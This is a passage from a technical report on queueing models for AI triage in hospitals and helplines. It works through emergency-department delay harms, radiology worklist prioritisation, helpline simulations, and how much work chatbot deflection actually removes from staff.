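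The Royal College of Emergency Medicine used the last of those rates to estimate 15,860 excess deaths in England in 2025. Its *How many deaths will it take before we see a meaningful plan* (2026) divides the 1,141,944 patients who waited 12 hours or more before admission to a ward by 72. The college calls the estimate conservative, with some reason, because it leaves out everyone who waited eight to twelve hours and assumes that harm stops rising after twelve. But it also assumes that delay caused all of the extra deaths, which neither study can establish. Frail patients may both take longer to treat and be more likely to die.

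The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because staff rush the sickest patients through. *Intensive care unit admission from the emergency department* found that patients who reached intensive care in under four hours died more often than those who took longer, but not after adjustment for other differences between the groups. AI triage creates the same problem when it works, because it moves sicker patients forward, so an unadjusted comparison could make shorter waits look dangerous.

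Delay also harms people other than the patient who waits. *Medical patient boarding in the emergency department as a source of crowding*, by Howlett, Cameron and Wood, studies boarding, the wait for a ward bed after doctors have decided to admit, in three English departments. In a typical 25-bed department, five more boarding patients were associated with ambulance responses 7.9 minutes slower for Category 2 emergencies and 51.9 minutes slower for the less urgent Category 3. Boarders stayed in hospital 8.6 hours longer for every four hours they had waited, which kept beds from the next patients, though an overfull hospital could cause both the wait and the longer stay. *Boarding and the crowding tax*, also from St Emlyn's, reports that other patients hardly suffer until boarders fill about a quarter of the department's beds. Beyond that point the harm to others accelerates, although each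 patient's own risk levels off with time.

Stroke gives a more precise curve, because the benefit of treatment fades over a few hours. *Door-to-Needle Optimization in Acute Ischemic Stroke* reviews nine randomised trials of alteplase, a drug that dissolves clots. Treatment within three hours multiplied the odds of a good outcome by about 1.75, and treatment between three and four and a half hours by 1.26. *A machine learning study of the effect of thrombolysis on outcome* used the British stroke registry to fit a straight line to the drug's effect on the log odds of leaving hospital with little or no disability. The effect started at 0.90 and reached zero at 328 minutes, slightly beyond the 300 minutes the data covered. On that line, treating a patient 20 minutes sooner raises the odds of that outcome by about 6 per cent. For surgery that removes the clot, *Success with incrementally faster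 times to endovascular therapy (SWIFT-EVT)* pooled five studies and found that each hour saved in the first four and a half hours multiplied the odds of living independently by 1.25.

A stroke unit can use these figures to estimate how many more patients would recover because of the minutes AI triage saves, provided that reading the scan is the step that delays treatment. A helpline or benefits office will rarely have such a good curve relating delay to outcomes. It can run its forecast with several plausible curves, and if the decision to use the AI depends on which one it picks, the choice of curve deserves more work than the accuracy of the software.

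### The Erlang A model

The remaining step before adding AI is to model the service without it. The single-adviser formula is unsuitable because it assumes that everyone waits until served.

The Erlang A model drops that assumption. It has random arrivals, exponential handling times and any number of staff, and each caller also has a limited amount of patience, which follows an exponential distribution. If patience averages 30 minutes, each person on hold has roughly a one-in-30 chance of hanging up in any given minute. The number of people who hang up per hour is therefore the number waiting divided by the average patience in hours. Using Little's law for the number waiting, and dividing both sides by the arrival rate, gives:

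share who give up = average wait / average patience

The average wait here includes the waits of people who hung up. A service can rearrange the formula to estimate average patience from its log, by dividing the total minutes all callers waited by the number who hung up. Suppose the ten callers who hung up before the AI menu arrived had each waited six minutes. All 100 callers together waited 90 × 12 + 10 × 6 = 1,140 minutes, so the estimate is 114 minutes. Averaging only the waits of those who hung up would give six minutes, because it ignores the 90 people who were willing to wait longer than they had to.

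The next table applies Erlang A to the line with one adviser and ten-minute calls, with an average patience of 30 minutes.

| Load | Mean wait if nobody gives up | Mean wait in Erlang A | Share who give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 minutes | 4 minutes | 14% |
| 0.9 | 90 minutes | 8 minutes | 25% |
| 1.1 | grows without limit | 9 minutes | 31% |

As load rises from 0.9 to 1.1, the average wait grows by less than two minutes, because impatient callers leave and keep the queue short. In a service like this, the average wait is a poor sign of overload, and the share of callers who give up is a much better one.

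### Two simulated helplines

Erlang A still assumes steady demand and staff who all do the same work. Researchers who modelled two real crisis services found those assumptions too restrictive, so they built simulations that follow each request through the service one event at a time.

de Boer, Mérelle and colleagues, in *A Call Center Model for Online Mental Health Support*, modelled 113, the Dutch suicide-prevention helpline. Telephone callers go straight to the helpline's staff, while chats first pass through a human triagist who can handle five at once and who forwards about half of them during the day. The simulation replayed the real arrival times, conversation lengths and staffing. Simulated and actual telephone waits both settled at around 80 seconds.

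The helpline had no records of how long staff take to prepare for a conversation or recover from it, so the team asked staff. For telephone calls, they estimated one minute of preparation and two of recovery, on top of an average call of 18 minutes. Leaving out those three minutes would make a load of 0.93 look like 0.8. Callers' patience was also an estimate, because few callers gave up. This estimate matters little while the helpline answers quickly, but the match at 80 seconds doesn't show that the model would be accurate for a service where many people leave.

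Open Up is such a service. Chiang and Law simulated 30 days of it 1,500 times, using the actual arrival times from November 2020 and modelling repeat users as willing to wait about one and a half times as long as new users. In the simulation 37 per cent of visitors reached a counsellor, against 38 per cent in reality. The model also included a flaw in the chat system, which did not remove users who had left, so counsellors had to open each of these dead chats and fill in a survey before closing it. Clearing them automatically would raise the share of visitors served by about four percentage points with no extra staff. If a baseline leaves out repairs like this one, evaluators may credit the improvement to an AI system that happens to include them.

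Forecasting demand was much harder than replaying recorded arrivals. When Chiang and Law used forecast arrivals instead of real ones, they expected 5,544 users in November 2020, but 9,175 came. They interpret the gap as a sign that repeat users made up about 40 per cent of traffic. In Open Up's own records, repeat users made up 29 per cent over the preceding year, and a poor forecast would also produce a gap that size. Until other evidence confirms the higher figure, it is safer to treat the gap as forecast error and test the AI under a wide range of demand.

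Matching the service's averages is a weak test of a baseline model. A stronger test compares the 95th percentile of waits and the share of people who give up, hour by hour, in months that weren't used to set up the model. The hardest test is to reproduce the effect of a past change, which matters because AI triage will create conditions that the service's records may not cover. Open Up had such a change on record. Before the study, its managers had hired more staff and advertised the service, and the share of users served hardly moved. The simulation predicts that going from 15 counsellors a day to 24 would raise that share from 37 to 55 per cent. The two results could be compatible, since advertising brings in more users and the simulation adds staff mainly at the hours when most people drop out. Running the model on the months when Open Up hired those staff would have tested the prediction.

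## AI that reorders the queue

Prioritisation in principle leaves staff with the same work, so forecasting its effect requires changing only the baseline model's rule for who goes next. Radiology has the best-developed forecasts of this kind. Thompson and colleagues at the FDA released their simulation as a free program called QuCAD, and Mastrianni and colleagues followed it with multi-QuCAD, for departments that run several AI systems at once.

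In their standard example, a single radiologist needs ten minutes per scan on average and works at a load of 0.8. As in the earlier table of 1,000 scans, one scan in ten is urgent and the software is the average device, with 95 per cent sensitivity and 89 per cent specificity. Without the software, urgent and non-urgent scans both wait 40 minutes on average.

### One queue becomes two

The software flags 19.4 per cent of scans. The radiologist reads these first and turns to the unflagged scans only when no flagged ones are waiting. Suppose for now that the radiologist stops reading an unflagged scan whenever a flagged one arrives, and later resumes it at the same point. Queueing theorists call this preemptive-resume priority.

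Under that rule an unflagged scan can never delay a flagged one. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, use this to treat the flagged scans as a simple queue with nobody else in it. The load from flagged scans alone is 0.8 × 0.194 = 0.155, and the single-server formula gives

wait of flagged scans = 10 × 0.155 / (1 − 0.155) = 1.8 minutes.

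When an unflagged scan arrives, there are on average 40 minutes of work ahead of it, the same as without the AI. But flagged scans keep arriving while the radiologist works through that backlog, and they take 15.5 per cent of the radiologist's time. That leaves 84.5 per cent for the backlog, so the average time to a first look is 40 / 0.845 = 47.3 minutes. Interruptions during the reading add 1.8 minutes, which brings the average total wait to 49.2 minutes.

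The 5 per cent of urgent scans that the software misses are in the unflagged queue. The average wait for all urgent scans is therefore

0.95 × 1.8 + 0.05 × 49.2 = 4.2 minutes,

a saving of about 36 minutes. Non-urgent scans now average 44 minutes instead of 40, because 11 per cent of them jump the queue as false alarms and the rest wait longer.

The mean wait across all scans is still 40 minutes. The radiologist is never idle while a scan is waiting, and scans take the same time on average whatever their label, so the reading order doesn't affect how many scans are in the department at any moment. By Little's law, the average wait can't change either. The AI only moves waiting from urgent patients to non-urgent ones. For every urgent patient who waits 36 minutes less, nine non-urgent patients each wait four minutes more. If harm rises in proportion to waiting time, this is worthwhile whenever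 a minute's delay is worse for an urgent patient than for a non-urgent one.

### Finishing the scan in hand

Many radiologists prefer to finish the scan they are reading before opening a flagged one. When a flagged scan arrives, the radiologist is busy 80 per cent of the time. If so, the current reading has an average of ten minutes left, because with exponential reading times the expected time left doesn't depend on the time already spent. The average delay is therefore eight minutes, and waiting behind other flagged scans raises it to 8 / 0.845 = 9.5 minutes. Unflagged scans wait an average of 47.3 minutes. The average wait for urgent scans is then 11.4 minutes, so the saving falls from 36 minutes to 29.

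When all reading times follow the same exponential distribution, the saving without interruption equals the saving with interruption multiplied by the load. At a load of 0.8, interrupting saves 1.25 times as much, the ratio Mastrianni and colleagues found in their simulations. This ratio approaches 1 as the load approaches 1. The proportional difference is largest in quiet departments, where there is little waiting to save.

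The general formulas for several priority classes in the multi-QuCAD paper reproduce these figures correctly, giving 9.5 and 47.3 minutes. The paper's separate formulas for two classes without interruption are actually the ones for interruption, so they give 1.8 and 49.2 minutes instead.

Thompson and colleagues assume interruption, so their 36-minute saving is close to a best case. The saving may be much smaller if the software only displays an alert without reordering the worklist. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a systematic review of 38 studies by Momin and colleagues, which found that software that reordered the list cut turnaround time by 43.7 per cent, while software that only notified radiologists cut it by 7.6 per cent.

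### A formula for the saving

The same steps give a general formula. Let W be the average wait without AI, F the wait of flagged scans, U the wait of unflagged scans and s the share of scans flagged. Because the overall mean doesn't change,

s × F + (1 − s) × U = W.

The average wait of urgent scans is

sensitivity × F + (1 − sensitivity) × U.

Taking U from the first equation and subtracting the second expression from W gives

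saving = (sensitivity − s) × (W − F) / (1 − s).

With interruption, W and F both come from the single-server formula, W at the full load and F at the load from flagged scans alone. Their difference works out as W × (1 − s) / (1 − load × s), and so

saving = (sensitivity − s) × W / (1 − load × s).

In the standard example this is (0.95 − 0.194) × 40 / 0.845 = 35.8 minutes.

The saving is positive whenever the sensitivity exceeds the share of scans flagged. That share is a weighted average of the sensitivity for urgent scans and the false-alarm rate for the others, so the saving is positive exactly when the software flags urgent scans more often than non-urgent ones. Any classifier that beats chance therefore shortens the average wait for patients with urgent scans. Flagging nobody or everybody saves nothing, because the order stays the same.

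| Load | Wait without AI | Flagged scans | Unflagged scans | All urgent scans | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 min | 0.6 min | 5.2 min | 0.8 min | 3.4 min |
| 0.5 | 10 min | 1.1 min | 12.1 min | 1.6 min | 8.4 min |
| 0.8 | 40 min | 1.8 min | 49.2 min | 4.2 min | 35.8 min |
| 0.95 | 190 min | 2.3 min | 235 min | 13.9 min | 176 min |

In their text, Thompson and colleagues put the saving at "about an hour" at a load of 0.8 and about two minutes at 0.3. Their summary chart, however, shows roughly 36 minutes at 0.8. This agrees with the formula, so 36 minutes is the figure to use.

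At every load in the table, this software removes between 80 and 93 per cent of urgent patients' wait. Load matters so much because it determines how long that wait is without AI. At a load of 0.8, a perfect classifier would save 39 minutes, only three more than the average device. Extra cover that brought the load down to 0.7 would shorten the wait by 17 minutes for everyone, including the patients whom the software misses. If a second radiologist were added and the number of scans doubled, keeping the load at 0.8, the wait without AI would fall to 18 minutes and the AI would save 16. How common the condition is matters less. If three scans in ten were urgent instead of one, the AI would save 33 minutes.

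The formula also shows why accuracy is a poor guide to the time saved. An example is the comparison between the standard device and a more cautious classifier with 60 per cent sensitivity and 98 per cent specificity.

| | Standard device | Cautious classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 60% |
| Specificity | 89% | 98% |
| Accuracy | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| Share of scans flagged | 19.4% | 7.8% |
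| Average wait, urgent scans | 4.2 min | 17.7 min |
| Saving | 36 min | 22 min |

The cautious classifier sorts 46 more scans in every 1,000 correctly, but shortens urgent patients' waits by 14 minutes less. Under prioritisation, a false alarm does little harm because it only moves forward a scan the radiologist was going to read anyway, which delays the others slightly. A miss leaves an urgent patient waiting the full time in the slower queue.

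### The order that staff already use

These savings are measured against a queue in order of arrival, but few services work purely that way. Referring doctors mark some requests as urgent and staff pull others forward, so an AI can help only the urgent patients still in the routine queue.

*Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* gives an idea of how many patients reordering might help. In 848 biopsies from the Welsh NHS, clinicians had put 34 of the 40 cancers on the urgent pathway. In a simulation on the stored samples, the software flagged all 40 and raised false cancer alerts on 23 other biopsies. The gain from reordering therefore came from six patients, but it could be large, since routine biopsies at the slowest site had a median turnaround of 26 working days. With only 40 cancers in the sample, catching all of them is still compatible with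 a miss rate of up to about 7 per cent.

AI triage can save the most time when the backlog is long. *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology* describes an earlier simulation by Annarumma and colleagues in which AI triage cut the average reporting delay for critical chest X-rays from 11.2 days to 2.7. A backlog that long usually means the service has been short of staff for weeks, and reordering the queue doesn't shorten the wait for other patients.

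### When reading times differ

The overall mean stays at 40 minutes only because flagged and unflagged scans take equally long to read. Urgent scans may well take longer, since the radiologist has findings to document and perhaps a doctor to telephone. Suppose they take 20 minutes on average and the others ten, with the load still at 0.8 and no interruptions. Without AI, the average wait is 47 minutes for all patients. With it, urgent patients wait 14 minutes on average, but the overall average rises to 51 because the radiologist now reads the slower scans first while many quick ones wait. If urgent scans were quicker to read, the overall average would fall. Thompson and colleagues also found that urgent patients saved more time when non-urgent scans took longer to read.

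A more serious problem arises if the AI changes how long readings take. Radiologists who disagree with a scan's label may spend extra time looking again for something the software seems to have detected. This is one form of anchoring, the tendency of a first opinion to influence later ones. The standard device mislabels 104 scans in every 1,000. If each of those took 20 minutes to read instead of 10, the average reading time would rise only from 10 to 11 minutes, but the load would rise from 0.8 to 0.88. If readings were not interrupted for urgent scans, urgent patients would wait 19 minutes on average, still far less than the 40 minutes without AI, but everyone else would wait 106 minutes.

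| | No AI | AI, reading times unchanged | AI, mislabelled scans take twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients | 40 min | 11 min | 19 min |
| Non-urgent patients | 40 min | 43 min | 106 min |
| All patients | 40 min | 40 min | 97 min |

A hospital that measured only flagged scans, or only urgent patients, would consider this a success. The doubling is an assumption, and the figures in a real department will probably differ. But an extra minute of reading per scan is easy to overlook, and at a load of 0.8 it is enough to make the system add a great deal of waiting instead of just redistributing it.

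Software that shortens readings can improve turnaround for all X-rays, which reordering alone can't do. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) reports that turnaround improved in every category, including normal X-rays, when a Singapore hospital combined AI reordering with AI-drafted reports. The median time to produce a report fell from two minutes to 32 seconds, which explains why no category took longer.

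### The patients the AI misses

An urgent scan that the AI misses waits 49 minutes on average, compared with 40 minutes without AI. In the standard example, the chance of waiting more than two hours for a first look increases proportionally more, from 7 per cent for a scan in the ordinary queue to 11 per cent for a missed urgent scan.

A missed scan is more likely to wait over two hours because the radiologist clears the backlog ahead of it more slowly, while that backlog varies as much as before. In two hours, flagged scans take about 19 minutes of the radiologist's time, which leaves 101 for the unflagged backlog. A missed scan therefore waits more than two hours if there are over 101 minutes of work ahead of it when it arrives, rather than 120 as before. Random variation in the number of flagged scans raises the chance of such a wait slightly further.

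| | Over 2 hours to a first look | Over 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Any scan, no AI | 7.3% | 0.7% |
| Missed urgent scan | 10.9% | 1.6% |
| All urgent scans, with AI | 0.5% | 0.08% |

With the standard device, the risk of waiting more than two hours falls to less than a tenth of what it was for urgent patients as a group, because 95 per cent of them move into a queue where waits that long almost never happen. The urgent patients it misses are worse off, and theirs are probably the cases a hospital will have to explain. An assessment should include both effects. With the cautious classifier, which misses 40 per cent of urgent scans, 3.4 per cent of all urgent patients would wait more than two hours, about six times as many as with the standard device.

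These chances assume steady demand and a radiologist who is always on duty. In real departments, demand and staffing vary with nights, shift changes and Monday mornings, and an urgent case that the AI misses at the start of a busy spell may wait until it ends.

### Limits on the longest wait

One remedy is to move any request to the front once it has waited for a set time, whatever the AI's label. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues tested such a limit in a simulation of the university hospital in Hamburg, described in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (2020). They took the intervals between new X-rays, and between finished reports, from 1,408 examinations over two weeks, so the simulated radiologist slowed down at night and stopped for telephone calls as the real ones did. They estimated how often each of eight findings occurred from 600 X-rays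 that a radiologist had labelled by hand. Two radiologists ranked those findings by urgency, with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) at the top.

The team simulated about a million X-rays under each rule. Times are in minutes, from the X-ray to the finished report.

| Rule | Pneumothorax, average | Pneumothorax, longest | Normal X-ray, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80.1 | 890 | 80.2 |
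| AI set for few false alarms | 35.6 | 1,178 | 113.9 |
| AI set for few misses | 36.7 | 1,293 | 101.8 |
| AI set for few false alarms, with a limit | 38.5 | 979 | 114.4 |
| Perfect classifier | 30.3 | 320 | 131.5 |

AI triage more than halved the average wait for pneumothorax but lengthened the longest by almost five hours. At the setting with the shortest average wait, the software missed 18 per cent of pneumothoraces. Reducing the miss rate to 5 per cent did not shorten the longest wait, probably because the software then raised four times as many false alarms for pneumothorax, and more for most other findings, all of which went ahead of the few cases it still missed. A limit on waiting time took more than three hours off the longest wait and added only three minutes to the average. Baltruschat and colleagues say that this brought the maximum back to the existing standard, but 979 minutes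 is still 89 minutes longer than the standard of 890.

The longest wait is also an unstable measure, because it depends on a single case among some 38,000 simulated pneumothoraces and grows with the length of the simulation. The 99th percentile would have been a better basis for comparing the rules. The classifier was trained mainly on X-rays of outpatients, but most of the hospital's X-rays are of inpatients. Baltruschat and colleagues therefore expect it to make more errors in practice than they simulated, which would make the limit more valuable.

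Even the perfect classifier cut the average only to 30 minutes, a smaller proportional saving than in the FDA model. This is probably because only 31 per cent of the hospital's X-rays were normal, which left fewer patients to overtake, and because moving up the queue does not help a patient while the radiologist is away from the desk.

If the limit on waiting time is too short, Baltruschat and colleagues point out, every X-ray ends up with the highest priority, and the department is back to reading in order of arrival. In the FDA example, a two-hour limit at a load of 0.8 would move roughly one unflagged scan in ten to the front, which would do little harm to flagged ones. At a load of 0.95, more than half of unflagged scans would reach that limit and overload the priority queue just when the AI could help most. A department could set a longer limit for busy periods, or decide what share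 of scans it is willing to promote and set the limit accordingly. Either way, it should test the limit at the highest load it expects.

### Urgent conditions that no AI looks for

AI triage can make patients wait longer if no device looks for their condition, and Mastrianni and colleagues used multi-QuCAD to calculate how much longer. Their main example is a list of brain scans showing three emergencies: a clot blocking a large artery, a subdural haemorrhage (bleeding between the brain and its tough outer membrane) and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding into the fluid-filled space around the brain). One device looks for clots on angiograms, and another looks for subdural bleeding on plain scans. No device looks for subarachnoid bleeding, although the team assumed it was more urgent than subdural bleeding.

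The team took the frequency of each condition from published studies and the accuracy of the devices from FDA clearance documents. Each reading takes 30 minutes on average, so at a load of 0.8 the average wait without AI is two hours for every patient. With these inputs and one radiologist who can be interrupted, the priority formulas give the following average waits in minutes.

| Condition | No AI | Clot device only | Both devices, one shared priority queue | Both devices, clots first |
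|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked artery | 120 | 11 | 18 | 13 |
| Subdural haemorrhage | 120 | 127 | 16 | 18 |
| Subarachnoid haemorrhage | 120 | 127 | 144 | 144 |

The second device shortens the wait for patients with subdural bleeding by nearly two hours and lengthens it by a few minutes for those with blocked arteries. It also makes patients with subarachnoid bleeding wait 24 minutes longer than they would with no AI. A department that evaluated each device on its own target condition would judge both successful.

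Ranking the devices, so that the radiologist reads suspected clots before suspected bleeds, keeps the second device from delaying clot patients, but subarachnoid patients still wait behind both groups. The subdural device examines the same plain scans on which subarachnoid bleeding appears, and occasionally flags one by mistake. When Mastrianni and colleagues raised that device's false-alarm rate far enough, the delay for subarachnoid patients became a time saving, but the subdural patients it was meant to help waited longer. Making a device more specific, which counts as an improvement on any accuracy score, can therefore lengthen the wait for an urgent condition that the device was never designed to find.

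The size of the delay depends on the mix of scans. The team found no data on how many are angiograms, so they assumed 30 per cent. They also assumed that each patient has at most one condition. Nobody has yet checked the multi-device model against a real department, because that requires the final diagnosis and timestamps for every patient on the list. A hospital can start with a simpler check on its own patients by listing the urgent conditions in its reading queue and recording the wait for each, including those that no device looks for.

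A limit on the longest wait would help these patients too, since it doesn't depend on what the AI was trained to find. An additional device for subarachnoid bleeding would help them more, but every device added lengthens the flagged queue. Once most of the list is flagged, that queue is nearly as slow as the original one.

### Staffing the unflagged queue

In all the rules so far, the radiologist reads flagged scans first. In *When AI Is Not Enough*, Junyang Cai and Noa Zychlinski of the Technion, an Israeli university, ask when that is right, given that some patients in the unflagged queue are ill. Their model has several radiologists and more scans than they can read, so some patients leave before their scans are read. The choice of rule therefore affects which scans get read at all, as well as their order.

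A standard rule for such services is to put staff on the queue with the highest value of

cost of waiting × service rate / abandonment rate.

The service rate is the number of scans a radiologist reads per hour. Each patient whose scan an extra radiologist reads would otherwise have waited until they gave up, which takes longer when the abandonment rate is low, and each hour of waiting does some harm. The harm that the extra radiologist prevents per hour is therefore the service rate times the average wait before giving up times the harm per hour of waiting.

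Cai and Zychlinski adjust the rule in two ways. First, they replace each quantity with its average over the patients in the queue, because the flagged queue mixes ill patients with false alarms and the unflagged queue mixes healthy patients with misses. Second, they add the benefit of correcting the AI's errors, which is the share of the queue that the AI got wrong, multiplied by the rate at which radiologists read such cases and the value of each correction. If missing the disease is very harmful, this benefit can make the unflagged queue the more valuable one to read. They prove that, under their assumptions, the adjusted rule becomes optimal as the department grows.

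The sensitivity below which the formula puts the unflagged queue first depends heavily on the inputs. In both examples here, correcting a miss is worth 150 units, correcting a false alarm is worth 10, and each unit of time an ill patient waits subtracts 2. If 15 per cent of patients have the disease and the AI's specificity is 90 per cent, the threshold is about 25 per cent. If 25 per cent have the disease, specificity is 85 per cent, and healthy patients give up waiting twice as fast as ill ones, the threshold rises to about 84 per cent. A device with 95 per cent sensitivity is above both thresholds, but one that performs worse on local patients than in its clearance tests might not be.

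In Cai and Zychlinski's simulations, the adjusted rule does clearly better than the standard one when the AI's accuracy is moderate, and the gap narrows as accuracy improves. The model's total score isn't suitable for choosing between AI systems, because it awards points when radiologists correct an AI error but none when the AI makes no error. In several of their examples, the score therefore falls as the software gets better. For the same reason, a negative score does not show that a department would be better off without AI, although Cai and Zychlinski suggest it does when anchoring is strong. Showing that would require a comparison with the cost of waiting in the same department without AI.

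They also limit the average wait, separately for patients who have the disease and for those who don't. This is better than limiting the average for flagged and unflagged scans, because patients whom the AI misses count towards the average for the ill. But an average can still hide long waits for those patients. If the AI has a sensitivity of 95 per cent and flagged scans wait 1.8 minutes, a department could keep the average wait for ill patients within ten minutes while those whom the AI missed waited 165 minutes.

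If a department eventually reads every scan, the reading order affects when radiologists correct errors, but not which errors they find. Flagged scans should then nearly always go first. In the FDA example, 49 per cent of flagged scans are urgent, compared with 0.6 per cent of unflagged ones. The case for reading unflagged scans early is strongest where the service can't reach everyone, and where a patient who leaves the queue goes home with an undetected illness.

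## AI that answers requests or turns them away

Deflection reduces the number of requests staff have to handle, which reordering the queue does not. It can therefore shorten the wait for everyone, including people with urgent problems that no software is designed to detect. But forecasts that treat closing 30 per cent of requests as removing 30 per cent of the work will overstate the gain.

### Fewer requests, nearly as much work

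Suppose an advice line has one adviser and receives 5.7 requests an hour. Handling times average ten minutes, so the load is 0.95. Three requests in ten are simple and take five minutes on average, while the other seven take 12.1. Handling times within each group follow an exponential distribution, whose mean square is twice the square of its mean. The mean squared handling time is therefore

0.3 × 2 × 5² + 0.7 × 2 × 12.14² = 221.

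With 0.095 requests arriving per minute, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives

wait = 0.095 × 221 / (2 × 0.05) = 210 minutes.

This is 20 minutes longer than the earlier figure for a load of 0.95, because mixing two kinds of request makes handling times vary more.

The service then installs an AI that answers and closes the simple requests. In the simplest forecast, the arrival rate falls by 30 per cent and nothing else changes, so the load falls to 0.665 and the wait to 22 minutes.

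The closed requests were shorter than the average used in that forecast. They took up only 1.5 of every ten minutes the adviser worked (0.3 × 5), so closing them removes 15 per cent of the work. The remaining requests average 12.1 minutes, the load is 0.808 and the wait is 51 minutes.

The forecast also assumes that closed requests stay closed. Some people may come back because the AI's answer was wrong or didn't fit their case, and they may take longer to help because the adviser has to clear up the confusion as well as answer the question. If one person in five comes back and each return contact takes 15 minutes, each closed request saves the adviser five minutes but adds an average of three (0.2 × 15). Closing 30 per cent of requests then removes 6 per cent of the work.

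| | Requests reaching the adviser per hour | Average handling time (minutes) | Load | Mean wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 5.7 | 10.0 | 0.95 | 210 |
| Simple forecast | 4.0 | 10.0 | 0.665 | 22 |
| Allowing for harder requests | 4.0 | 12.1 | 0.808 | 51 |
| Allowing for returns as well | 4.3 | 12.4 | 0.893 | 104 |

The AI still halves the wait, because at a load of 0.95 removing even 6 per cent of the work makes a large difference. But if a manager had promised callers a wait of 22 minutes, the actual wait would be almost five times as long.

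Closing a request saves staff time only if the share of people who return, multiplied by the handling time of a return, is less than the handling time of the original request. In this example, the limit is 5 / 15, or one in three. The wait is back at 210 minutes at a slightly lower share, 32 per cent, because returns make handling times more uneven. If 40 per cent return, the mean wait is more than nine hours.

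Cutting staff in line with the simple forecast would be worse. A line with ten advisers and 57 such requests an hour also has a load of 0.95. If its manager deflects 30 per cent of requests and lets three advisers go, the load should stay at 0.95 according to the simple forecast. But the remaining work would keep 8.9 advisers busy, so the seven left would face a load of 1.28, and the queue would grow until people gave up. At Kaiser, where a triage team of nine shrank to three, Romeo reports that some of the work moved to automated tools. Counting the requests those tools handled would not be enough to show whether three people could manage the rest.

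*Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) gives a general condition for staff to keep up when a chatbot tries every request and passes its failures to one member of staff. The workload from each type of request is its arrival rate times the share the chatbot fails to resolve times the average time staff take to handle it. Staff can keep up only if these workloads add up to no more than 1. An overall deflection rate can't replace this sum. If an AI closed 30 per cent of all requests and those requests averaged 15 minutes each, it would remove 45 per cent of the work on the advice line, three times as much as if it closed the same number of five-minute requests.

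In their model the chatbot always recognises when it has failed, so nobody leaves with a wrong answer and comes back. Allowing for returns adds a second term for each type:

load = sum over types of arrival rate × (share not closed × handling time + share closed × share returning × handling time of a return).

Most services can take handling times from logs that predate the AI. The share of people who return is harder to measure, because a service has to recognise the same person across telephone, chat and email. This share also measures only workload, because the people who don't return include both those whose problem the AI solved and those who gave up, some of whom may have had urgent requests.

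### Fast drafts and slow repairs

AI may also do part of the work on a request and leave staff to finish it. In Bartolucci and Vivo's illustration, where AI drafts cut the average task from an hour to 51 minutes but made handling times much more uneven, staff time per task has two parts:

staff time = checking time + rework, if an error gets past the check.

Every task takes half an hour to check. An error escapes in 15 per cent of tasks, and those tasks later need a further two hours and 20 minutes on average. The mean time per task is therefore 0.5 + 0.15 × 2.33 = 0.85 hours. Bartolucci and Vivo call it a "variance wedge" when the average task gets shorter but the average wait gets longer.

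Whether this happens depends on the load. The wait is shorter with AI only if

(1 + c² with AI) / (1 + c² without) < (mean time without AI / mean time with AI)² × (spare capacity with AI / spare capacity without),

where c² is again the measure of how much handling times vary, and spare capacity is 1 minus the load. The left side measures how much more uneven the work has become. The right side is the most unevenness that the queue can absorb, and it grows when the AI saves more time per task or when the service has little capacity to spare. In the illustration the left side is 2.25 / 1.10 = 2.05 throughout.

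| Load without AI | Limit on the right side | Wait without AI (hours) | Wait with AI (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.59 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 0.76 | 2.04 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 3.25 | 5.0 | 3.1 |

At a load of 0.9, the AI more than doubles spare capacity, from 0.1 to 0.235, and this outweighs the occasional long repair. At a load of 0.5, spare capacity rises only from 0.5 to 0.575, and the long repairs outweigh the gain.

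To apply the test, a service needs its current load and handling times, and the mean and variance of staff time per task with the AI, including all later corrections. The variance is the hardest to estimate because a few long cases largely determine it. A two-week pilot would miss any error discovered in the third week, so it would make the AI look quicker and more predictable than it is.

Bartolucci and Vivo prove that if all tasks are alike, the shortest wait comes from sending either every task through the AI or none. Tasks nearly always differ, though, and then a mixture can be best. A benefits office might use AI drafts for changes of address, where errors are rare and easy to fix, but not for disputed claims.

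### Rescuing an overloaded queue

When the load is above 1, the first task is to stop the queue growing. Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI can do this only under two conditions. The AI route must use less staff time per task than manual work, counting both checking and expected rework. Enough tasks must also take that route. With capacity set to one hour of staff time per hour, the minimum share is

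(arrival rate × manual time − 1) / (arrival rate × (manual time − time with AI)).

If 1.1 tasks arrive each hour in the same illustration, the minimum share is 0.1 / (1.1 × 0.15), or 61 per cent. Above 1.18 tasks an hour, even sending every task through the AI would not be enough. The service can still be slow when the conditions are met. At 1.1 tasks an hour with every task on the AI route, the load is 0.935 and the mean wait is nearly 14 hours.

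Deflection is the special case in which checking time is zero. On the advice line, each request the AI closes saves staff five minutes but adds an average of three when people come back, so the AI passes the test on staff time. However, it removes only 6 per cent of the work, so it can stop an overloaded service's queue from growing only if the load is below about 1.06. At a load of 1.1, the simple forecast would predict a fall to 0.77. The true figure would be 1.03, and the queue would still grow, though more slowly.

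The calculation leaves out rework that falls outside the service. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that the AI route therefore appears to take less work than it does when its errors fall on customers, other teams or later reporting periods. Their conditions also treat checking time as fixed, although staff may check less when they are busy.

### A randomised trial at Alibaba

The best evidence on how much work an AI leaves for staff comes from Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese online marketplace. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial there in August 2024, covering 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. For the second half of the month, 302 workers had an AI agent, built on a large language model, that could talk to customers and carry out the steps needed to resolve standard problems. The other 345 worked without it.

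The company's software classified only 5.8 per cent of chats as suitable for the AI, and the rest needed a person. In the AI group, each worker supervised the AI on the suitable chats and handled the rest directly, with about three chats open at once. A simpler chatbot had already answered the easiest questions before this sorting, so the trial measured what a more capable AI adds to a service that already deflects requests.

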